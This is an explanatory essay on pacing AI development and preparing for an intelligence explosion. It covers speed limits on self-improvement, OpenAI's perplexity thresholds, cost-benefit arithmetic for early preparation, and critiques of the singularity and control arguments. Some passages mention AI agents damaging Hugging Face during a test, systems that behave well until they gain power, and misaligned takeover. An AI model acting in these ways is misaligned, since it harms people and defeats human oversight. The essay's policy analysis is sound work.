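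### A speed limit on self-improvement

The speed limit is the proposal most directly aimed at an intelligence explosion. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. In his outline for a law, Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

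A wait of this kind sets a minimum for Ord's generation times, which rules out infinite growth by a finite date but still allows very fast growth. The table assumes that every generation doubles software quality and that training takes no time.

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Most growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67-million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

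Software now improves about sixfold a year, so even the 90-day wait allows much faster progress than today's. The 14-day wait hardly limits an explosion. Its main value is probably that it gives people two weeks to test a model before that model influences its successor.

The rule may also have a loophole. A developer can improve a model many times after its main training run, and if these updates don't count as new models, the loop could keep running without a wait. Either way, the older models can continue their research during any wait.

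### OpenAI's proposed threshold

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

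To measure capability, they suggest combining other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

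A rule could at least refer to this number, and OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore comply with a perplexity threshold and still make its models much more capable by teaching them to reason for longer. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

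*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

### Objections to slowing down

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. Amodei takes this seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The usual reply is that a delay postpones the benefits, while a catastrophe would end them. If AI would bring equal benefits every year for the next hundred years and a disaster would destroy them all, losing one year is worthwhile as long as the delay lowers the chance of disaster by more than about one percentage point. The lower risk doesn't help anyone who dies during the delay, however, and the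 argument holds only if people use the time well, which depends on having a plan.

Competition is a stronger objection, because a company that slows down alone may only change who builds a superintelligence. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September pause hurt the company competitively, according to Altman and Brockman, and that they decided to pause without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

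How long a company can pause without falling behind depends on its lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. On that estimate, a leading company that stopped completely for eleven days would lose about 9% of its lead over open models, and one that stopped for six weeks would lose about a third. A year is three times as long as the entire lead. Followers that partly copy the leader's models might slow down too, in which case the lead would shrink more slowly. So a company can probably pause for several weeks on its own, but the extra year or two that Amodei wants would require most of its competitors to slow down as well.

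For the same reason, Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build it first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he would combine pacing with restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy. The restrictions might protect the American lead long enough to allow a slowdown, but they also give Beijing a reason to see pacing as a way of keeping China behind, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

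Others think pacing is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes a leading company can set an example that others follow, but Mowshowitz objects that they will also follow its lead in racing towards superintelligence.

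The remaining objection is about who gets to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doesn't want the AI industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. It raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, eleven days before it announced its delay. A slowdown might help the leading companies by making it harder for others to catch up.

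Commercial motives don't make the argument for pacing wrong, and a race could concentrate power too. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else, and an unrestrained intelligence explosion could give one company or state that advantage. But Karpf's objection is a good reason to prefer Amodei's proposed law to OpenAI's agreement between companies, even though a government could abuse the law to protect a favoured company. Legislators could reduce that danger by applying the same threshold to every company and leaving officials no choice about whom to stop. They would need a measure that works across companies and that outsiders can check, and perplexity doesn't yet do either.

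## Why the problem may be necessary even if it is hard

A law like the one Amodei proposes would take years to pass and enforce. Nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion will start before then, or ever, and no constraint proposed so far comes with a guarantee. Some people conclude that the work is premature, while others think the uncertainty is a reason to start now. Their argument runs as follows:

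1. An intelligence explosion is possible.
2. Its outcome could be irreversible.
3. Useful preparation takes longer than the warning may last.
4. Partial constraints reduce the danger.
5. So people have to start work before they know the date or the direction.

The argument depends most on the claim about preparation and warning. Governments should care about a possible, irreversible disaster, but that possibility alone doesn't mean they need to hurry. If they could prepare in a week and were sure of a year's warning, they should wait, because they would know more by then. But in the model where improvements arrive at random, an observer may need 17 months to be sure that progress is accelerating, and may then have less than two months left.

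MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. The United States would have bombed Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

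People and institutions would not speed up with the technology. For example, a key meeting on whether to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine in the United States took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because regulators have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The argument for an early start applies mainly to slow measures, such as a treaty or a new agency, which can take years, because a company can stop a training run in a day.

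### What a late start costs

Suppose preparation takes L years, and each year an explosion starts with probability p if it hasn't started already. The probability that it starts before people are ready is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If preparation takes five years and the yearly chance is 10%, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, even if the work starts today.

| Yearly chance of onset | Work starts today | In two years | In five years |
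|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 52% | 65% |
| 3% | 14% | 19% | 26% |
| 1% | 5% | 7% | 10% |

The reason to prepare early is the chance that an earlier start makes a difference. The 41% doesn't measure that chance, because it covers the cases in which even an immediate start would be too late. If unfinished preparation is worthless, starting today instead of next year helps only if the explosion begins in the sixth year. The probability of that is (1 − p)⁵ · p, which is 5.9% if the yearly chance p is 10% and 0.95% if it is 1%.

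Suppose an explosion has a 10% chance of ending in an irreversible disaster if people are unprepared, and a 9% chance if they are prepared. Starting a year earlier then prevents a disaster with a probability of about one in 1,700 at the higher yearly chance, and one in 10,500 at the lower one. If the earlier start costs a billion dollars, it is worthwhile on average if the disaster would be worse than losing $1.7 trillion at the higher chance, or $10.5 trillion, about a tenth of the world's yearly output, at the lower one. If it costs a trillion dollars, the loss has to be a thousand times larger, which is about 15 years of world output at the higher chance and 90 years at the lower one.

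So a low probability weakens the argument without defeating it, and the weakening matters most for expensive measures. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above 50%, and they consider it quite possible that one will start in the next ten years. A constant 0.7% chance per year would make an explosion more likely than not within a hundred years, so the urgency comes from the claim about the next decade, on which forecasters disagree.

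### What a superintelligence could solve later

Perhaps people should work on alignment now and leave the rest of this work until later. On this view, no other preparation will matter if a misaligned superintelligence takes over, and an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than people can.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do far more of the searching. But they think other problems will arise before a superintelligence can help, or have solutions available only for a limited time.

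| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding drug candidates by hand | Yes | Later AI would make the early effort insignificant |
| Governing advanced nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though a few people should study it now |
| A group using AI to seize a country | No | It could happen first, and the group might then control the superintelligence |
| Rules for resources in space | No | Governments may reach major agreements around 2027, and the last one has lasted nearly sixty years |
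| Choosing who is in charge | No | Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years |

A deal between rivals to share power also has to come early, because once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to sign. Neither the United States nor China knows yet which of them would build a superintelligence first. If each extra bit of the world's resources is worth less to them than the last, both would prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on winning. For example, if a country values its share at the square root of that share, a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2.

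It may not have a reason to keep its promise either. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is "very challenging", though they hope AI could help. Signing an agreement early would help little unless the two countries also built the means to enforce it before either could ignore the other.

Alignment is the clearest case of a problem that people can't leave to an aligned superintelligence, since they would have to solve it before they could build one. Less capable AI systems could do much of the work, but people would still have to judge whether to trust the results.

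### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the argument's starting premise. He denies that there is good reason to expect the intelligence of self-improving AI to grow ever faster until it exceeds the average human's by orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, so showing that such growth is physically possible isn't enough.

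Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish get caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at their usual pace between 1971 and 2014 only because companies did far more research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad attributes this decline to the problems getting harder, not to the researchers, so replacing people with AI wouldn't remove it. He also expects physical limits and bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to build factories, to slow progress.

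His most distinctive argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

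Whether growth is linear, however, depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad could reply that this only shows that it is unclear what "intelligence" measures, and he does ask his opponents to define it. But people need to know what a system can do, and a gain that looks modest on one scale can be enough to beat everyone.

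The exponent β in the growth equation already accounts for Thorstad's point that discoveries get harder to find, and estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed doesn't settle the matter either. Thorstad objects that Chalmers relied on a single moment in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. One year of faster progress is weak evidence of a long run of faster progress for the same reason.

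The argument for early work also doesn't require anything as strong as the singularity hypothesis, which Thorstad criticizes. A burst that packed several years of research into a few months and then stalled could still leave people with decisions they can't undo. Thorstad concludes that nobody should place substantial confidence in the singularity hypothesis, but that conclusion is compatible with a 1% chance each year of a smaller burst.

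But if growth is slower, he thinks the case for catastrophe is harder to make. Other groups would have time to compete with the leading system, and people would have time to react. A less powerful system might be unable to disempower humanity even if that were its goal. And if the danger is far off, it may be better to leave safety work to later generations, who will be richer and better informed. For example, safety methods designed for the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades might be largely useless for today's neural networks.

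This last objection to starting early is the most serious. Amodei partly shares it, which is why he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The best response is to begin with work that doesn't depend on how AI systems are built, such as training inspectors or agreeing on how to report accidents. Technical research may lose its value sooner, but it is most likely to stay useful if today's systems are the ones that start automating their own development.

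### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor object less to growth than to the idea that a misaligned system would get the chance to do catastrophic harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A system might behave well only until it had enough power, but they see such deception as an engineering problem that developers can study by examining the system's internals.

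The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. OpenAI stopped the agents and strengthened its safeguards, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had trusted them with anything important. Gradual adoption gives little protection against a system that causes harm while its developer is still testing it or using it for research.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. More observations wouldn't similarly reveal whether a nuclear war will happen.

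The asteroid example supports preparation more than they intend. If the decisive measurements had been due after the last date for launching a mission to deflect it, space agencies would have had to decide whether to launch when the estimated chance of impact was 2%. Waiting for research to resolve an uncertainty makes sense only if the answer will arrive in time. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the idea that people can set speculative risks aside or put off preparing for those that aren't immediate.

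The two sides agree more in practice than their forecasts suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They support early warning systems, more research on AI risks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which they expect to be useful whatever AI turns out to be.

The main conflict is over who should have powerful AI. Keeping it in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few points of control. Spreading it widely would give more people the means to defend themselves, but would make a dangerous system harder to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor favour spreading it cautiously while staying ready to change course. If an intelligence explosion gave only a few months' warning, it might be too late to change course, because nobody can recall a model that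 people have already downloaded.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back an enormous fortune tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if the promised sum is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives more than the wallet is worth, so you should hand it over if you go by expected value. Critics suspect that arguments about superintelligence work the same way, by making the loss so large that the probability hardly matters.

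Narayanan and Kapoor add that the probabilities have no basis. Car insurers can count past accidents, and poker players can calculate the odds from the cards, but AI risk has no similar past cases and no exact model, so estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2023) also warns that attention to superintelligence could divert resources from more certain problems and encourage risky policies.

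One way to test the argument is to limit the loss. If the disaster killed everyone now alive, about eight billion people, and each life were valued at only a million dollars and future generations at nothing, the loss would be $8,000 trillion. At a yearly chance of 1%, spending a billion dollars to start a year earlier was worthwhile if the loss was at least $10.5 trillion, so it would still be worthwhile if the assumed benefit of preparation were about 750 times too high. A measure that costs a trillion dollars would not be worthwhile at 1%, but it would be at 10% if the assumed benefit were less than five times too high.

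The case for cheap preparation therefore doesn't depend on vast numbers, and it holds even with errors as large as those Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their objection is much stronger against expensive measures, where a tenfold error changes whether the measure is worthwhile.

Some people would rather choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They also hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This approach avoids relying on doubtful probability estimates, and it works well for incident reporting or research funding. It works less well when every option could do serious harm. For example, a government that declines to estimate the probabilities still has to decide whether to cap computing power, when a cap might needlessly hold back medicine and having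 none might allow a catastrophe.

### Rules written too early

A framework designed before anyone understands the danger may also restrict the wrong things. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption. The US government restricted its export, proposed guaranteeing officials a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

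Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who admires their original essay but thinks the dangers of AI may justify unusual government powers. They expect such powers to grow because, if competitors can match the leading models within months, limits on a few companies will soon stop working, and governments will be tempted to restrict open models, publications and perhaps even where researchers may move.

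The encryption rules were reversible, but correcting them took years. A bad rule would do more damage if AI progress were ten times as fast, and it could also give officials and the companies it favours a reason to defend it.

Experts disagree about whether some measures would help or hurt. Amodei wants to slow the growth of capabilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list ways to slow an intelligence explosion, but one of their suggestions is to make it start sooner. If developers found more of the possible software improvements now, automated researchers would have fewer left to find all at once, so progress might be slower at its peak. If they are wrong, an earlier start would only leave less time to prepare.

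The best answer, from Chan and colleagues, is to prepare measures now and activate them only when the evidence justifies them. Nobody then has to set a limit that may soon be obsolete. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Such commitments impose little burden until the condition is met. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend being willing to change course dramatically and choosing measures that would be useful in many different futures. Rules with an expiry date would help too, because their supporters would have to justify them again.

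### If nobody can guarantee control

Some people accept that the danger is real and conclude that partial constraints are not enough. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) gives an extreme version of the premise behind this view. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. Rudnick argues that anyone who can limit what it does must be at least as intelligent as it is, so no human can. Since he also regards control as a necessary step towards AI that values human life, it seems to follow that nobody should build a superintelligence.

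The weak point is the claim that only an equal can impose limits. Rudnick himself mentions a fungus that invades an ant's muscles and makes it climb a plant and bite into a leaf. The fungus controls the ant despite being less intelligent. He replies that his claim is only about superintelligences, which protects it from the counterexample but also means that no existing case can support it. An engineer who never connects a machine to a network limits what it can do, at least for a while, without being cleverer than the machine.

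But the case against building doesn't depend on a claim this strong. If constraints lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, they would have worked as well as partial constraints can, and the remaining risk would still be far too high for most people. Constraints might also increase the overall danger by making companies confident enough to build something they otherwise wouldn't.

This is the best objection to the premise that partial constraints reduce the danger, because that premise depends on how people respond to the constraints. But it isn't a reason to put off the work. A ban would also need years of preparation, including finding the chips, agreeing on inspections and persuading rival governments to join. No one could guarantee that a ban would hold, so research on control would still be useful.

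### Two meanings of "necessary"

If somebody is going to build a superintelligence, safety requires a reliable way to limit or direct it. Without one, things might still turn out well, but only by luck. The method also has to exist before the system does, because people can't rely on a system they don't trust to make itself trustworthy. If the plan is not to build a superintelligence at all, safety depends on a ban that works.

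Most other preparations are not necessary in this sense. An auditor inside a company and an incident report may each catch problems the other misses, so safety doesn't depend on any one preparation. They are worth doing if they reduce the risk enough to justify the resources they take.

Even though safety would require a solution, whether to work on the problem also depends on cost. A sprinkler system may be the only way to save a warehouse from a fire at night, but whether the owner should install one depends on its price and how likely a fire is. Under the assumptions above, a 1% yearly chance of disaster is enough to justify spending on research, inspection and incident reporting. Measures that cost a trillion dollars need a yearly chance of about 1.4% to break even, and a much higher one to leave room for errors in the assumed benefit.
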